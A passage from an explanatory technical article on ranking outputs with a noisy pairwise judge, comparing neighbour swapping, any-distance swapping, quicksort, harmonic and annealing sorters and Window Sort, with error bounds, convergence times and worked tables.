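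A judge that errs on one comparison in five thus maintains an order in which fewer than one pair in 100 is wrong. This is possible because most of the wrongly ordered pairs are close together in the list. Detailed balance implies that any two adjacent outputs are in the wrong order with probability exactly p, so the average number of inversions can never be below p(n−1). At p = 0.2, adjacent pairs account for 19.8 of the 32.8 inversions. The three-output table applies to any three consecutive places in a longer list, because rearranging three consecutive outputs affects only the inversions among them. In that table, the outer two outputs are in the wrong order 8.6% of the time. The same calculation gives 3.2% for outputs three places apart and 1.1% for those four apart.

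Long misplacements are rare. Bhatnagar and Peled (2013) prove in *Lengths of Monotone Subsequences in a Mallows Permutation* that, for every q below 1, a given output is t or more places from its true rank with probability at most 2q^t. With 100 outputs, the chance that any of them is that far off is at most 200q^t. At p = 0.2 and t = 6 this is 4.9%, so the maximum dislocation is at most 5 with at least 95% probability, compared with around 90 in a random order. The growth with log n therefore holds for every p below one half, not just below one third. *The two-sided infinite extension of the Mallows model for random permutations* (2011) shows for an infinite list that dislocations grow no faster than the logarithm of n to base 1/q, and conjectures that this rate is exact. At p = 0.2 the base is 4, so making the list four times as long adds about one place to the largest dislocation.

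| Error rate p | Average inversions among 100 outputs | Of these, between adjacent places | Maximum dislocation, with at least 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.3 | 9.9 | at most 3 |
| 0.2 | 32.8 | 19.8 | at most 5 |
| 0.3 | 73.3 | 29.7 | at most 9 |
| 0.4 | 191 | 39.6 | at most 20 |

On a long list, an order this close to the truth is still almost never exactly right. The true order has probability 1/Z, where Z is the product of (1−q^i)/(1−q) for i from 1 to n, a formula Bhatnagar and Peled quote. At p = 0.2, this probability is 61% for three outputs, as in the table of orders, but about one in two trillion for 100. The true order is still the most likely single order, but vastly more orders have about 33 inversions. The process therefore fails on any long list by the standard of Feige and colleagues, who count a ranking with a single reversed pair as a failure, though it does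 well when measured by inversions and dislocation.

### Why convergence takes about n² comparisons

Swapping two neighbours removes at most one inversion. A random order of 100 outputs has about 2,475 inversions and the long-run order has about 33, so getting from one to the other takes more than 2,400 swaps, even if every swap removes an inversion. In general, a random order of n outputs has about n²/4 inversions and the long-run order has only a constant multiple of n, so the number of comparisons must grow at least like n².

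The actual number is several times higher, because many of the randomly chosen pairs are already in the right order and some verdicts are wrong. Suppose the best output starts at the bottom of the list. On average, one in n−1 comparisons is between it and the output above, and it moves up if the judge is right. Once it has left the bottom, comparisons with the output below are just as likely, and it moves down if the judge errs. Averaged over all comparisons, it gains (1−2p)/(n−1) places per comparison. Climbing the whole list therefore takes about n²/(1−2p) comparisons, or about 16,700 for 100 outputs at p = 0.2.

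Benjamini and colleagues proved that for every fixed p other than one half, the *mixing time* is at most a constant times n². The mixing time is the number of steps after which the probabilities of all the orders are close to their long-run values, whatever the starting order. Their proof also uses 0-1 sequences. They run one copy of the process from each starting order, using the same picks and coin tosses for all copies. In each sequence, the copy that started fully reversed stays at least as disordered as the others. When that copy first becomes sorted, all the others must be sorted too, and from then on they move together. Once this has happened in every sequence, the current order no longer depends on the starting order. To bound how long the reversed copy takes, they treat the 0s as particles that drift in one direction and cannot pass each other, a standard model in statistical physics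 called the *asymmetric exclusion process*.

Labbé and Lacoin (2016), in *Cutoff phenomenon for the asymmetric simple exclusion process*, found that a long list starting in fully reversed order, the worst case, takes about 2n²/(1−2p) comparisons to converge. This is twice as many as a single output needs to cross the list. The extra time comes from congestion, because when the whole better half starts below the whole worse half, the 0s at the back cannot advance until those in front have moved. Convergence is also abrupt. On a long list, the distribution changes from almost completely different from the stationary one to almost identical to it as the number of comparisons goes from slightly below this total to slightly above it.

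Their theorem on other starting orders implies that a random start needs only half as many comparisons, about n²/(1−2p). Gavenčiak and colleagues used the same expression as a rough guide when they planned their simulations. They ran the process 300 times per setting, mostly on lists of about 512 items, and recorded when the average number of inversions came within 5% of its long-run value. For error rates up to 0.2, this took between n² and 2n² comparisons, while the formula gives between n² and 1.67n². At p = 0.4 the formula gives 5n², or 50,000 comparisons for 100 outputs.

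At p = 1/2 the drift disappears. *Mixing Times of Markov Chains for Self-Organizing Lists and Biased Permutations*, by Bhakta, Miracle and colleagues, reports David Wilson's result that the mixing time then grows like n³ log n. This slow convergence does not matter in practice for ranking, because the judge's verdicts contain no information and the long-run order is completely random.

Sweeping through the list systematically may save a constant factor over picking neighbours at random, but it does not change the growth rate. Diaconis and Ram analysed sweeps that run down the list and back up, comparing each pair of neighbours in turn. Their rule always swaps a pair that is in the wrong order, and swaps a pair in the right order with probability p/(1−p). This differs slightly from a noisy judge's rule but has the same stationary distribution. Starting from the worst order, about n/2 sweeps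 of 2n comparisons are enough, or n² comparisons in all.

Gheissari, Lee and Vigoda (2025), in *Mixing of general biased adjacent transposition chains*, prove that the mixing time is still of order n² when each pair has its own error rate, provided that all the rates are below one half by some fixed margin. Without such a margin, the mixing time can grow exponentially. Bhakta and colleagues construct a case where this happens, in which the judge is more often right than wrong on every pair but is within about 1/n² of a coin toss on many of them. The list settles into a well-mixed state with many inversions and is extremely unlikely to pass through the few intermediate orders that lead to the sorted one.

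The n² comes from outputs that start far from their true rank. If an output starts only five places away in a list of 100, the same calculation gives about 830 comparisons at p = 0.2. Neighbour swapping therefore needs far fewer comparisons when the list is already nearly in order.

### What it costs to keep no record

For 100 outputs, n² to 2n² comparisons means 10,000 to 20,000, but there are only 4,950 distinct pairs. At least half of the comparisons are therefore repeats, and in practice these are concentrated among outputs of similar rank. The process thus relies heavily on the judge's errors being independent each time it sees the same pair. It also gives the judge mostly close pairs, which under a constant p are no harder than any others.

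The process makes poor use of these repeats. If the judge has compared two outputs 20 times and preferred the same one 16 times, a method that kept the votes could be nearly certain of their order. But neighbour swapping uses only the next verdict to decide whether they change places, and that verdict is still wrong with probability p. Running the process for longer leaves the average at 33 inversions. At this error rate, a method that uses its records well needs roughly 2,900 comparisons to find the exact order with high probability.

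Taking a majority vote at every step lowers the effective error rate and so reduces the number of inversions. With three votes per step, p falls from 0.2 to 0.104 and the long-run average falls from 33 inversions to 13. Convergence from a random start then takes about 12,600 steps, or 38,000 votes. With nine votes per step, the average falls to two inversions and convergence takes about 94,000 votes. With 33 votes per step, the long-run order is exactly right about 99.5% of the time, but convergence takes around 330,000 votes. Merge sort with 33 votes per comparison takes at most 18,909 votes and is exactly right at least 97% of the time.

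## Comparing outputs at any distance

When the swap range r is n, the swapping process picks two positions from anywhere in the list. In a list of 100 outputs, they are about 34 places apart on average, so a single verdict can move an output most of the way to its proper place or, if wrong, just as far away from it. The list settles much sooner than when only neighbours are compared, but into a much worse order.

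### The long-run order of three outputs

Neighbour swapping has a simple long-run distribution because the moves between any two orders balance. Gavenčiak and colleagues show that this detailed balance fails once the process may compare outputs two or more places apart. Their proof follows the list around a cycle of four orders:

A, B, C → B, A, C → B, C, A → C, B, A → A, B, C.

Each of the first three moves swaps neighbours after a wrong verdict, and the last swaps the outer two outputs after a right one. Every pair is equally likely to be picked, so we can leave that factor out, and the cycle has probability p³(1−p). The reverse cycle takes one wrong verdict and three right ones, so its probability is p(1−p)³. At p = 0.2 these are 0.0064 and 0.1024. Detailed balance would require them to be equal (Kolmogorov's criterion), so it does not hold here.

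The conflict also appears in the formula for neighbour swapping, where each extra inversion multiplies an order's probability by p/(1−p), or 0.25 at p = 0.2. The order C, B, A has three inversions, so the formula makes it 0.25³ ≈ 0.016 times as likely as A, B, C. But swapping the outer two outputs also turns one order into the other, and balancing that swap requires a ratio of 0.25, so no distribution can satisfy both conditions.

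Without detailed balance, finding the probability of each order generally means solving for all n! orders at once. This is easy for three outputs. Let w be the long-run probability of A, B, C and z that of C, B, A. By symmetry, the two orders with one inversion have the same probability, x, and so do the two with two inversions, y. In the long run the list must leave each order as often as it arrives there. At p = 0.2 this gives

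0.6w = 1.6x + 0.8z (for A, B, C),

1.2x = 0.2w + 1.6y (for B, A, C),

2.4z = 0.2w + 0.4y (for C, B, A).

In the first equation, for example, a wrong verdict on any of the three pairs moves the list out of the order A, B, C, and right verdicts return it from other orders. Together with w + 2x + 2y + z = 1, the equations give w = 68/135, x = 22/135, y = 8/135 and z = 7/135.

| Order | Inversions | Neighbours only | Any distance |
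|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 61.0% | 50.4% |
| B, A, C | 1 | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| A, C, B | 1 | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| B, C, A | 2 | 3.8% | 5.9% |
| C, A, B | 2 | 3.8% | 5.9% |
| C, B, A | 3 | 1.0% | 5.2% |

The average number of inversions rises from 0.49 to 0.72. The fully reversed order has the largest relative change in probability, becoming more than five times as likely because a single mistake can now completely reverse the right order. In the long run, the list jumps from the right order to the reversed one about 2.4 times as often as it jumps straight back. The rest of the time, it recovers through the orders in between.

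Comparing outputs at any distance also makes the order of neighbouring outputs less reliable. The first two outputs are in the wrong order 27.4% of the time, up from 20%, because a comparison with the third output can put a new output next to one it has not just been compared with.

### A total that grows with the square of the list

With three outputs the loss of quality is moderate, but it grows quickly with the length of the list. To show this, Gavenčiak and colleagues treat a judge that errs with probability p as one that answers correctly with probability 1−2p and otherwise tosses a fair coin. The two judges behave identically because half of the coin tosses give the wrong answer, which makes the error rate p.

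Now stop the process after a long time and consider the last comparison that each output took part in. With probability p, this comparison was a coin toss that moved the output to its partner's position. The process had picked that position at random, so it has essentially nothing to do with the output's quality, and the output has stayed there since. The proof counts only half of these outputs, so that it never counts both outputs from one swap. That leaves pn/2 outputs on average, each (n²−1)/(3n) places from its true rank on average, as in a random order. The total dislocation is therefore at least

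(pn/2) × (n²−1)/(3n) = p(n²−1)/6.

For 100 outputs and p = 0.2, this counts ten outputs, each about 33 places off, for a total dislocation of 333. Total dislocation is at most twice the number of inversions, so the average number of inversions is at least 167. Neighbour swapping averages about 33 inversions.

The growth rate matters more than these numbers. For any fixed p above zero, total dislocation and inversions both grow like n², as they do in a random order. Gavenčiak and colleagues also prove that weighted inversions are at least pn³/648, so they grow like n³, again as in a random order.

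The upper bounds in the same theorem are of order p^(1/3) n² for inversions and total dislocation, and p^(1/2) n³ for weighted inversions. The proof tracks the weighted inversions from step to step. Swapping two outputs changes this score by the distance between their positions times the gap in their true ranks. In the long run, the average increase from wrong verdicts must equal the average decrease from right ones. The increase is at most of order pn² per step, since neither the distance nor the gap can exceed n. If the list has many inversions, many of them must involve outputs far apart in both position and rank, because at most n pairs are at any given distance. Right verdicts on those pairs would then reduce the score faster than the errors could raise it.

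These upper bounds confirm that the order improves as p approaches zero, but they are weak at realistic error rates. With explicit constants, the argument guarantees fewer inversions than a random order only when p is below about 0.7%.

### How bad the order is for 100 outputs

The two bounds leave a wide gap, but a direct calculation gives the exact position of the best output. Suppose it is currently first. It loses that place if the process compares it with any of the other n−1 outputs and the judge errs. To regain first place, it has to be compared with the one output that is there, and the judge has to be right. If P is the long-run probability that the best output is first, balancing the two gives

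P(n−1)p = (1−P)(1−p).

For 100 outputs and p = 0.2, the probability P that the best output is first is 3.9%, compared with 1% for a random order and 75% for neighbour swapping. P is low because, with comparisons at any distance, the best output can lose first place through an error in any of its 99 possible comparisons, but can regain it only when compared with the output currently in first place.

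The same reasoning gives the chance that the best output is among the first m:

m(1−p) / [m(1−p) + (n−m)p].

This equals one half when m = pn. A judge that errs on one comparison in five therefore ranks the best of 100 outputs outside the top 20 about half the time, and the best of 1,000 outside the top 200 about as often.

Total dislocation follows from a similar count, the number of the k best outputs that are below a line drawn after the first k places. This count changes only when the process compares an output above the line with one below it, and the probability of each change depends only on the current count. The count is therefore a simple Markov chain, and it has detailed balance even though the full order does not. An output that is d places from its true rank is on the wrong side of d lines, so total dislocation is the number of misplaced outputs, in both directions, summed over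 all the lines.

For 100 outputs and p = 0.2, the total is about 2,350, which is seven times the theorem's lower bound and 71% of the random average of 3,333. There must therefore be at least about 1,170 inversions. A similar count gives about 47,000 weighted inversions, compared with 83,325 for a random order and about 53 for neighbour swapping.

| Error rate p | Best output first, neighbours only | Best output first, any distance | Average places from true rank, any distance |
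|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 50% | 7 |
| 0.1 | 89% | 8.3% | 18 |
| 0.2 | 75% | 3.9% | 24 |
| 0.3 | 57% | 2.3% | 27 |
| 0.4 | 33% | 1.5% | 31 |

In a random order of 100 outputs, the average is 33 places. At p = 0.2, neighbour swapping keeps it below one.

The lower bound is so far off because it treats every output outside its count as perfectly placed. A correct verdict does little to repair a large misplacement. Suppose an output of rank 50 is in position 90, and the judge correctly prefers it to an output of rank 70 in position 10. Swapping them moves the first output from 40 places too low to 40 places too high, because the verdict contains no information about how far either output should move.

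The calculation also shows that dislocation falls slowly as the judge improves. On a long list of n items with a small error rate p, total dislocation is about (π/4)√p n², so cutting p to a quarter only halves it. With neighbour swapping, by contrast, the number of inversions falls roughly in proportion to p.

### Swap ranges in between

Gavenčiak and colleagues prove that, for ranges r between 1 and n, inversions and total dislocation are at least of order prn in the long run, and weighted inversions at least of order pr²n. The coin-toss description explains why these bounds grow with r. When the judge guesses, an output is equally likely to end up in either of two positions, about r/2 places apart on average if r is much smaller than n. At most one of these positions is correct, so the guess leaves the output at least r/4 places from its true rank on average. By this argument, with 100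 outputs, r = 10 and p = 0.2, the total dislocation is roughly 100 or more.

Nobody has proved matching upper bounds. The evidence that these rates are correct comes from simulations by Gavenčiak and colleagues on lists of about 512 items. For error rates up to 0.3, the long-run number of inversions grew in proportion to nr, and weighted inversions in proportion to nr². The growth slowed for ranges of 128 and above, probably because a list of 512 has fewer pairs at long distances than at short ones, which makes the average distance between compared items less than half the range.

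The estimates of convergence time for ranges above 1 also come from simulations. The analysis is harder without detailed balance, and Gavenčiak and colleagues leave it to future work. In their simulations, the time fell as the range r grew, roughly in proportion to n²/r. For r = n the results were less conclusive but suggested a time of order n log n. This would agree with Persi Diaconis's theorem that shuffling a deck by exchanging random pairs of cards takes on the order of n log n steps. Convergence is harder to measure when r is large because the long-run order is not much better than the random starting order.

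For larger ranges, their rough guide of n²/(1−2p) comparisons becomes

n² / [r̄(1−2p)],

where r̄ is the average distance between the two positions compared. The measured times were between 0.2 and 2.3 times this value. For 100 outputs and p = 0.2, it gives the following:

| Swap range r | Average distance r̄ | Estimated comparisons to converge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16,700 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 3,100 |
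| 100 (any distance) | 33.7 | 500 |

For r = n the estimate grows in proportion to n, without the logarithm, so the growth rate at that end remains uncertain.

In the simulations, doubling the swap range r roughly halves the number of comparisons needed but roughly doubles the number of inversions left at the end. The product of the two counts stays near n³, up to a constant that depends on p. At the middle setting r = √n, for example, both counts are on the order of n^1.5.

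Which range is better therefore depends on how many comparisons a developer can make. Suppose the limit is 500 comparisons for 100 outputs at p = 0.2. The score of a random order is 83,325. One neighbour comparison removes about 10 weighted inversions on average at first, and later ones remove fewer, so all 500 lower the score by at most about 5,000. A comparison at any distance initially removes about 340, and after 500 of them the score is close to its long-run value of 47,000. That is still a poor ranking, but it is far better than neighbour swapping can produce with 500 comparisons. After 20,000 comparisons, the any-distance score would still be at 47,000, while the neighbour-swapping score would be near 53.

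This trade-off applies to a process that keeps one fixed range and remembers only the current order. Other noisy-sorting methods can avoid it. The insertion method of Feige and colleagues finds the exact order with high probability using order n log n comparisons. Gavenčiak and colleagues point out that even a perfect judge needs at least order n log n comparisons to reduce the number of inversions to order n^1.9, or to any lower power of n. A range of √n takes many more comparisons than this minimum, so schedules that combine long and short distances might need fewer.

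### Quicksort with one verdict per comparison

Quicksort has the same weakness if the judge compares each pair only once, because a mistake in comparing an output with the pivot moves that output past everything between the two.

Alonso, Chassaing and colleagues, in *Quicksort with unreliable comparisons*, analysed the number of inversions this leaves. For a fixed error rate and a long list, the average is about

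pn² × (2−p) / [2(1 + 2p − 2p²)].

At p = 1/2 this gives n²/4, the random average. At p = 0.2 it gives about 1,360 inversions for 100 outputs, or 55% of the random average. If p is small but the list is long enough to contain many errors, the average is close to pn². *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* compares this with asking about every pair once and using the answers directly, which gives about pn²/2 wrong pairs. Quicksort needs far fewer comparisons but gets roughly twice as many pairs wrong, because it infers the order of most pairs from answers about other pairs.

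The earliest mistakes do the most damage. *Sorting with unreliable comparisons*, another version of the paper by Alonso and colleagues, calculates the average number of inversions that come from the first round, in which quicksort compares the whole list with one pivot. It is

p(n²−1)/3 − p²(n−1)(n−2)/6.

For 100 outputs and p = 0.2, this is about 600 inversions from 99 comparisons. About 20 of those comparisons are wrong, so each wrong one adds roughly 30 inversions. The leading term is the number of misplaced outputs, about pn, times the average distance between a random output and a random pivot, about n/3. The lower bound for swapping at any distance is half this product. In later rounds the parts are shorter, so a mistake cannot move an output as far. The paper proves that the limit on new inversions per round starts at pn²/3 and falls by a third each round.

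The result also varies a lot between runs. At p = 0.2, the variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 180 inversions for 100 outputs, compared with 6.6 for neighbour swapping. On a long list, this variation comes almost entirely from the choice of pivots, because the effects of individual errors average out. With few errors, their positions matter too. For 100 outputs and an error rate of 1%, the average is about 100 inversions and the standard deviation about 65, largely because a mistake adds more inversions if it happens early and involves an output far from the pivot.

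In a small experiment reported in *Beyond efficiency*, Ackley (2013) sorted 1,000 shuffled decks of 52 cards with a comparison routine that gave a random answer 10% of the time. Bubble sort, which repeatedly passes through the list and swaps neighbours that seem out of order, ended with a much smaller total dislocation than quicksort or merge sort. Ackley attributes this to bubble sort's short moves, which limit the damage from each fault, and its repeated comparisons, which repair many faults. Quicksort and merge sort became competitive when they repeated each comparison six times and used the most common answer.

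Ackley then added a second fault, which made the routine repeat its previous answer half the time, regardless of which cards it was comparing. Bubble sort's total dislocation rose to nearly 90, while quicksort's exceeded 550 and merge sort's exceeded 650. A random order of 52 cards averages 901. Repeating each comparison six times helped less with this fault, and both faster methods still had totals above 250. Bubble sort's short moves therefore gave some protection even when the errors were not independent.

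But more comparisons do not always make a method more accurate. In *Robustness versus Performance in Sorting and Tournament Algorithms*, Elmenreich, Ibounig and Fehérvári (2009) tested several methods on lists of random numbers, adding noise to both numbers before each comparison. In their main comparison, with 50 numbers and 10% noise, merge sort was more accurate than the insertion sort they tested and used fewer comparisons. They attribute the insertion sort's inaccuracy to the way one faulty comparison can affect the positions of all the other items. The noise caused errors mostly between close numbers, so distant comparisons were more reliable than the basic model assumes. The results therefore do not directly test the model's predictions for a constant p.

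The most accurate method in their tests was a round robin, which compares every pair once and ranks the items by number of wins. Like swapping at any distance, it mostly compares distant items. But a wrong verdict in a round robin changes two items' totals by only one win each, and errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. In the swapping process, one wrong verdict can move an item across the whole list, because the process acts on each verdict separately.

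## Combining distant and nearby comparisons

When the swap range is fixed, a process that converges faster ends with a worse order. A schedule that mixes distances might avoid this trade-off, since long swaps could move each output close to its correct position and short swaps could correct the order among nearby outputs.

Distant comparisons look more attractive if the judge makes fewer mistakes on them. Geissmann and Penna (2016), in *Sort well with energy-constrained comparisons*, built this into their model. Each item has a numerical value, and when two values differ by g, the judge orders the items correctly with probability

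λ^g / (λ^g + λ^(−g)).

The number λ ≥ 1 represents the effort put into each comparison. At λ = 1 the judge picks at random, and raising λ makes it more accurate on every pair. The judge follows the Bradley-Terry formula with scores proportional to the values, and its errors are independent.

In one simulation, Geissmann and Penna started with the numbers 1 to 50 in reverse order and set λ to e^(1/5). At that setting, the judge errs on 40% of pairs with adjacent ranks, 12% of pairs five ranks apart and 1.8% of pairs ten ranks apart. Swapping items at any distance converged faster, but swapping only neighbours ended with fewer weighted inversions. The same pattern appeared with 200 items, where the long-run order deteriorated at much lower noise levels under swapping at any distance than under neighbour swapping.

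Neighbour swapping again has a simple long-run distribution. Write q for λ^(−2). If two neighbours differ by g in value, a wrong verdict on them is q^g times as likely as a right one, and swapping them changes the weighted inversions by exactly g. Detailed balance therefore gives

probability of an order with W weighted inversions = q^W / Z,

where Z is the sum of q^W over all orders. The weights here are differences in value, which equal the gaps in true rank when the items are the numbers 1 to n.

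Long misplacements lower an order's probability far more in this model than under a constant error rate, where the exponent was the number of inversions. If A and F change places in a perfect order of six, for example, the exponent is 25 instead of nine. With q = 0.25, the swapped order is about one quadrillionth as likely as the perfect order in this model, compared with about one 260,000th under a constant error rate.

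Geissmann and Penna prove that, for any three items that are not all identical, neighbour swapping is more likely than swapping at any distance to have them in the right order. For three equally spaced outputs and q = 0.25, solving the balance equations gives chances of 65.1% for neighbour swapping and 60.1% for swapping at any distance. With a constant error rate of 0.2, the chances are 61.0% and 50.4%, so greater accuracy on the distant pair narrows the gap without closing it. They also prove the result for one good item among n−1 identical worse ones. All the comparisons that matter then have the same error rate, so the good item is in its place as often as the best output is under a constant p. For longer lists of distinct items, the evidence that neighbour swapping produces a better final order comes from simulations.

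### Demanding more evidence for a long swap

With any-distance swapping, a single verdict can move an item across the whole list. To prevent this, Geissmann and Penna compare two items k places apart k times and swap them only if every verdict favours the swap. They prove that this process has exactly the same long-run distribution as neighbour swapping.

Take two items k places apart whose values differ by g. Swapping them changes the weighted inversions by kg, so under the neighbour-only distribution the worse order is q^(kg) times as likely as the better one. A wrong verdict on the pair is q^g times as likely as a right one, so k wrong verdicts in a row are q^(kg) times as likely as k right ones. Under this distribution, swaps from the better order to the worse are therefore as frequent as swaps back. Geissmann and Penna reach the same ratio by replacing the long swap with a chain of 2k−1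 neighbour swaps and multiplying their probabilities.

The rule relies on their error formula. With a constant error rate, swapping the outer two outputs in A, B, C adds three inversions, while swapping the outer two in B, A, C adds only one, so no fixed number of verdicts for pairs two places apart could balance both swaps.

It also makes many long swaps rare. Suppose that in the 50-item simulation two items are 25 places apart and in the wrong order. The chance that all 25 verdicts approve the swap depends heavily on how far apart the items are in true rank:

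| Gap in true rank | Error rate of one verdict | Chance that the swap goes through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 12% | 4% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 64% |
| 20 | 0.03% | 99% |

Very different items can still cross the list quickly, but items of similar rank have to move in short steps. If the judge erred on one pair in five however different the items were, a correct swap over 34 places, the average distance in a list of 100, would succeed about once in 2,000 attempts. The process would be slower than neighbour swapping because most of its steps would be spent on distant pairs that almost never swap.

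Pairs already in the right order need fewer than two verdicts on average, because judging can stop at the first vote against the swap. A swap over k places that goes through needs all k verdicts. In simulations on 100 items, the careful rule reduced the weighted inversions faster than neighbour swapping did, and at an intermediate noise level it ended with a clearly better order than any-distance swapping. Geissmann and Penna do not prove how fast it converges.

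### Using every distance

Another approach is to propose long swaps less often. Olesker-Taylor (2025), in *A Randomised Approach to Distributed Sorting*, analyses a *harmonic sorter*, which picks two positions with probability proportional to 1 divided by the distance between them. It is therefore ten times as likely to pick a given pair of neighbours as a given pair ten places apart. For a list of 100, the comparisons divide up as follows:

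| Distance between the positions | All pairs equally likely | Harmonic sorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 24% |
| 2–3 | 4% | 19% |
| 4–7 | 8% | 17% |
| 8–15 | 14% | 15% |
| 16–31 | 25% | 13% |
| 32–63 | 34% | 9% |
| 64–99 | 13% | 2% |

With a perfect judge, the harmonic sorter needs on the order of n(log n)² comparisons to sort any list. Neighbour swapping takes order n² in the worst case, and picking all pairs with equal probability takes order n² log n. Neighbour swapping picks each neighbouring pair often but moves an output only one place at a time. When all pairs are equally likely, a single swap can move an output to its proper place, but the pair required for that swap comes up only once in n(n−1)/2 comparisons on average.

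The proof labels the better half of the outputs 0 and the rest 1, so every 0 belongs in the upper half of the list. The first stage lasts until the top quarter contains almost only 0s and the bottom quarter almost only 1s, which takes order n log n comparisons. The next stage repeats the argument on the middle half of the list. An output there has half as many possible partners, but the process picks each of those pairs about twice as often, so this stage takes about as long as the first. After about log₂ n stages, every 0 is in the upper half. Waiting for every output in a region to be correctly placed would add another factor of log n, so each stage ends when about 99% of them are. The proof shows that the remaining mistakes do little harm later.

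Olesker-Taylor suspects that no fixed set of probabilities for the pairs can do better than order n(log n)². The method also suits parallel judging, since one version compares n/4 separate pairs at once (25 pairs for 100 outputs) and finishes in order (log n)² rounds.

Any-distance swapping converges in an estimated 500 comparisons for 100 outputs at p = 0.2. It converges this quickly because it settles into a poor order and never reaches the slow final stage of sorting. Olesker-Taylor's n² log n for equally likely pairs is the time a perfect judge needs to sort the list completely, and correcting the last few mistakes takes most of that time. Let M be the number of outputs from the better half that are in the lower half of the list. Equally many from the worse half are in the upper half, so M² of the 4,950 pairs would reduce M if compared correctly. A perfect judge needs about 700 comparisons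 to reduce M from 25, the average in a random order, to 5, and about 7,200 more to reduce it to zero. With a judge that errs on one comparison in five, M stops falling at about 17, where wrong verdicts raise it as often as right ones lower it.

Reversed neighbours are especially slow to correct. A list of 100 outputs in the order B, A, D, C, F, E and so on has 50 reversed pairs. If the judge is perfect, only comparisons of those pairs change the order. Correcting all 50 takes on average about 22,300 comparisons if every pair is equally likely to be chosen, 1,900 with the harmonic sorter, and 450 if only neighbours are compared.

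Olesker-Taylor's bounds grow by only a constant factor if the process sometimes leaves a wrongly ordered pair as it is. The factor is 1.25 if it misses one swap in five. But in the model, the process never swaps a pair that is already in the right order, and an error-prone judge would regularly cause such swaps.

In a list of 100, the harmonic sorter compares outputs about 12 places apart on average. If it kept running at p = 0.2, the coin-toss argument used for fixed swap ranges suggests that its wrong swaps would bring total dislocation to roughly 240 or more, compared with at most 66 for neighbour swapping. On longer lists the average distance grows like n/(2 ln n), so total dislocation would grow at least like n²/log n, which is only slightly slower than the n² of a random order.

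### Shrinking the swap range over time

The long swaps do this damage because they continue after the list is nearly in order. Gavenčiak and colleagues therefore asked whether reducing r over time could work better than any fixed r, and specifically whether it could reach an average number of inversions proportional to n in fewer than order n² comparisons. They compared the idea to *simulated annealing*, an optimisation method that gradually restricts its random changes, and left the question open.

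With a perfect judge, shrinking the distance between compared items works very well. *Spin-the-bottle Sort and Annealing Sort* (Goodrich, 2010) studies methods that pass through a list and compare each item with a randomly chosen partner. If the partner can be anywhere in the list, the method takes order n² log n comparisons on some lists. Annealing sort limits the partner's distance and halves the limit every two passes until it reaches a power of log n. It then halves the limit further, with more comparisons per item in each pass, and finishes with order log n passes over neighbours. It sorts the list with very high probability, using order n log n comparisons in total. Goodrich asked whether some version could do the same with a judge that errs at random, and he too left this open.

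A rough calculation suggests that shrinking the range should also help with an error-prone judge. Moving an output L places takes about nL/(r̄(1−2p)) comparisons, by the estimate used for fixed ranges, where r̄ is the average distance compared. Suppose the process has converged at one range, most outputs are within a few multiples of that range from their true ranks, and the range then halves. The next stage needs only a constant multiple of n comparisons. There are about log₂ n halvings, so the total is of order n log n. Nobody seems to have proved this. The difficulty is showing that, at every stage, few outputs are much further from their true ranks than the current range.

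The intermediate ranges are necessary. Any-distance swapping leaves order n² inversions, and neighbour swapping removes at most one per comparison, so a schedule that went straight from r = n to r = 1 would still take order n² comparisons. Starting with quicksort does not avoid this if the judge gives one verdict per comparison, because the inversions it leaves also grow like n², by the formula in *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*

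Quicksort does work as a first stage if the comparisons are accurate. Giakkoupis, Kiwi and Los (2024), in *Naively Sorting Evolving Data is Optimal and Robust*, consider a list whose true order keeps changing slightly. They prove that neighbour swapping keeps the total dislocation at order n and the maximum at order log n. If every item starts within Δ places of its true rank, reaching this state takes order n(Δ + log n) comparisons. That is order n² from a bad starting order, but running quicksort first reduces it to order n log n.

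Giakkoupis and colleagues note that their analysis does not work for noisy comparisons, but the estimate for a noisy judge and a fixed true order also grows with the starting distance. If an earlier stage had brought all 100 outputs to within 15 places of their true ranks, neighbour swapping at p = 0.2 would need about 2,500 comparisons to finish.

The question is easy to answer if each step can use a majority vote. Annealing sort makes order n log n comparisons, and taking order log n votes on each makes every majority correct with high probability. The list is then exactly sorted after order n(log n)² votes, far fewer than n² for a long list. But merge sort with majority votes also takes order n(log n)² votes, so shrinking the range of comparisons doesn't improve the growth rate. It remains open whether a process that acts on each single verdict can do as well.

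An algorithm can also limit the harm from wrong verdicts between distant outputs by counting verdicts before it moves anything. *Sorting with Recurrent Comparison Errors* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2017) presents Window Sort, which is designed for persistent errors. Starting with w = n/2, Window Sort compares each output with up to 2w outputs on either side, reorders the list according to the number of wins within these windows, then halves w and repeats. As in a round robin, one wrong verdict changes an output's estimated rank by only one place.

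For error rates below 1/16, a version of Window Sort provably produces a ranking with total dislocation of order n on average and, with high probability, maximum dislocation of order log n. Simulations of the standard version suggest that the total stays linear for error rates up to about 1/5. The final ranking is therefore as good as the one from neighbour swapping, up to constant factors, but Window Sort takes order n² comparisons because its first windows cover the whole list. Geissmann and colleagues later reduced the time to order n log n by inserting outputs in batches and repairing the order locally after each batch.

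## When asking again returns the same mistake

Repeating a comparison helps only if the judge can answer differently the second time. A language model set to always pick its most probable next word gives the same verdict whenever it sees the same prompt. Yagubyan found that even judges that sample their words at random repeat their verdicts on many pairs. A developer who pays for one human rating per pair also has only one verdict to work with. *Noisy sorting without resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) gives a football league and a panel in which one expert compares each pair as examples of settings where comparisons can't be repeated.

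Majority voting doesn't help when errors are persistent, because repeating a comparison returns the same verdict. At p = 0.2, a majority of 33 votes is still wrong 20% of the time, and merge sort with 33 votes per comparison would produce the same ranking as with one.

Neighbour swapping also fails, because it relies on later verdicts to undo earlier mistakes. Suppose the true order of three outputs, from best to worst, is A, B, C, and the judge compares them correctly except that it prefers C to A. If the list reaches the order B, C, A, it stays there with the best output last, because the judge prefers B to C and C to A. Each swap removes exactly one disagreement between the list and the judge's fixed verdicts, so the process always stops. It stops at the first order in which the judge prefers each output to the one directly below it, however far that order is from the true one.

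### Evidence from other outputs

With only those three verdicts, no method could do better than guess, because the orders A, B, C and B, C, A and C, A, B each contradict exactly one of them. In a longer list, other comparisons can outweigh a wrong verdict. Suppose the judge wrongly prefers the output ranked 16 to the one ranked 11, but correctly compares both with the four outputs between them. The output ranked 11 beats all four and the output ranked 16 loses to all four, so eight of the nine verdicts support the right order.

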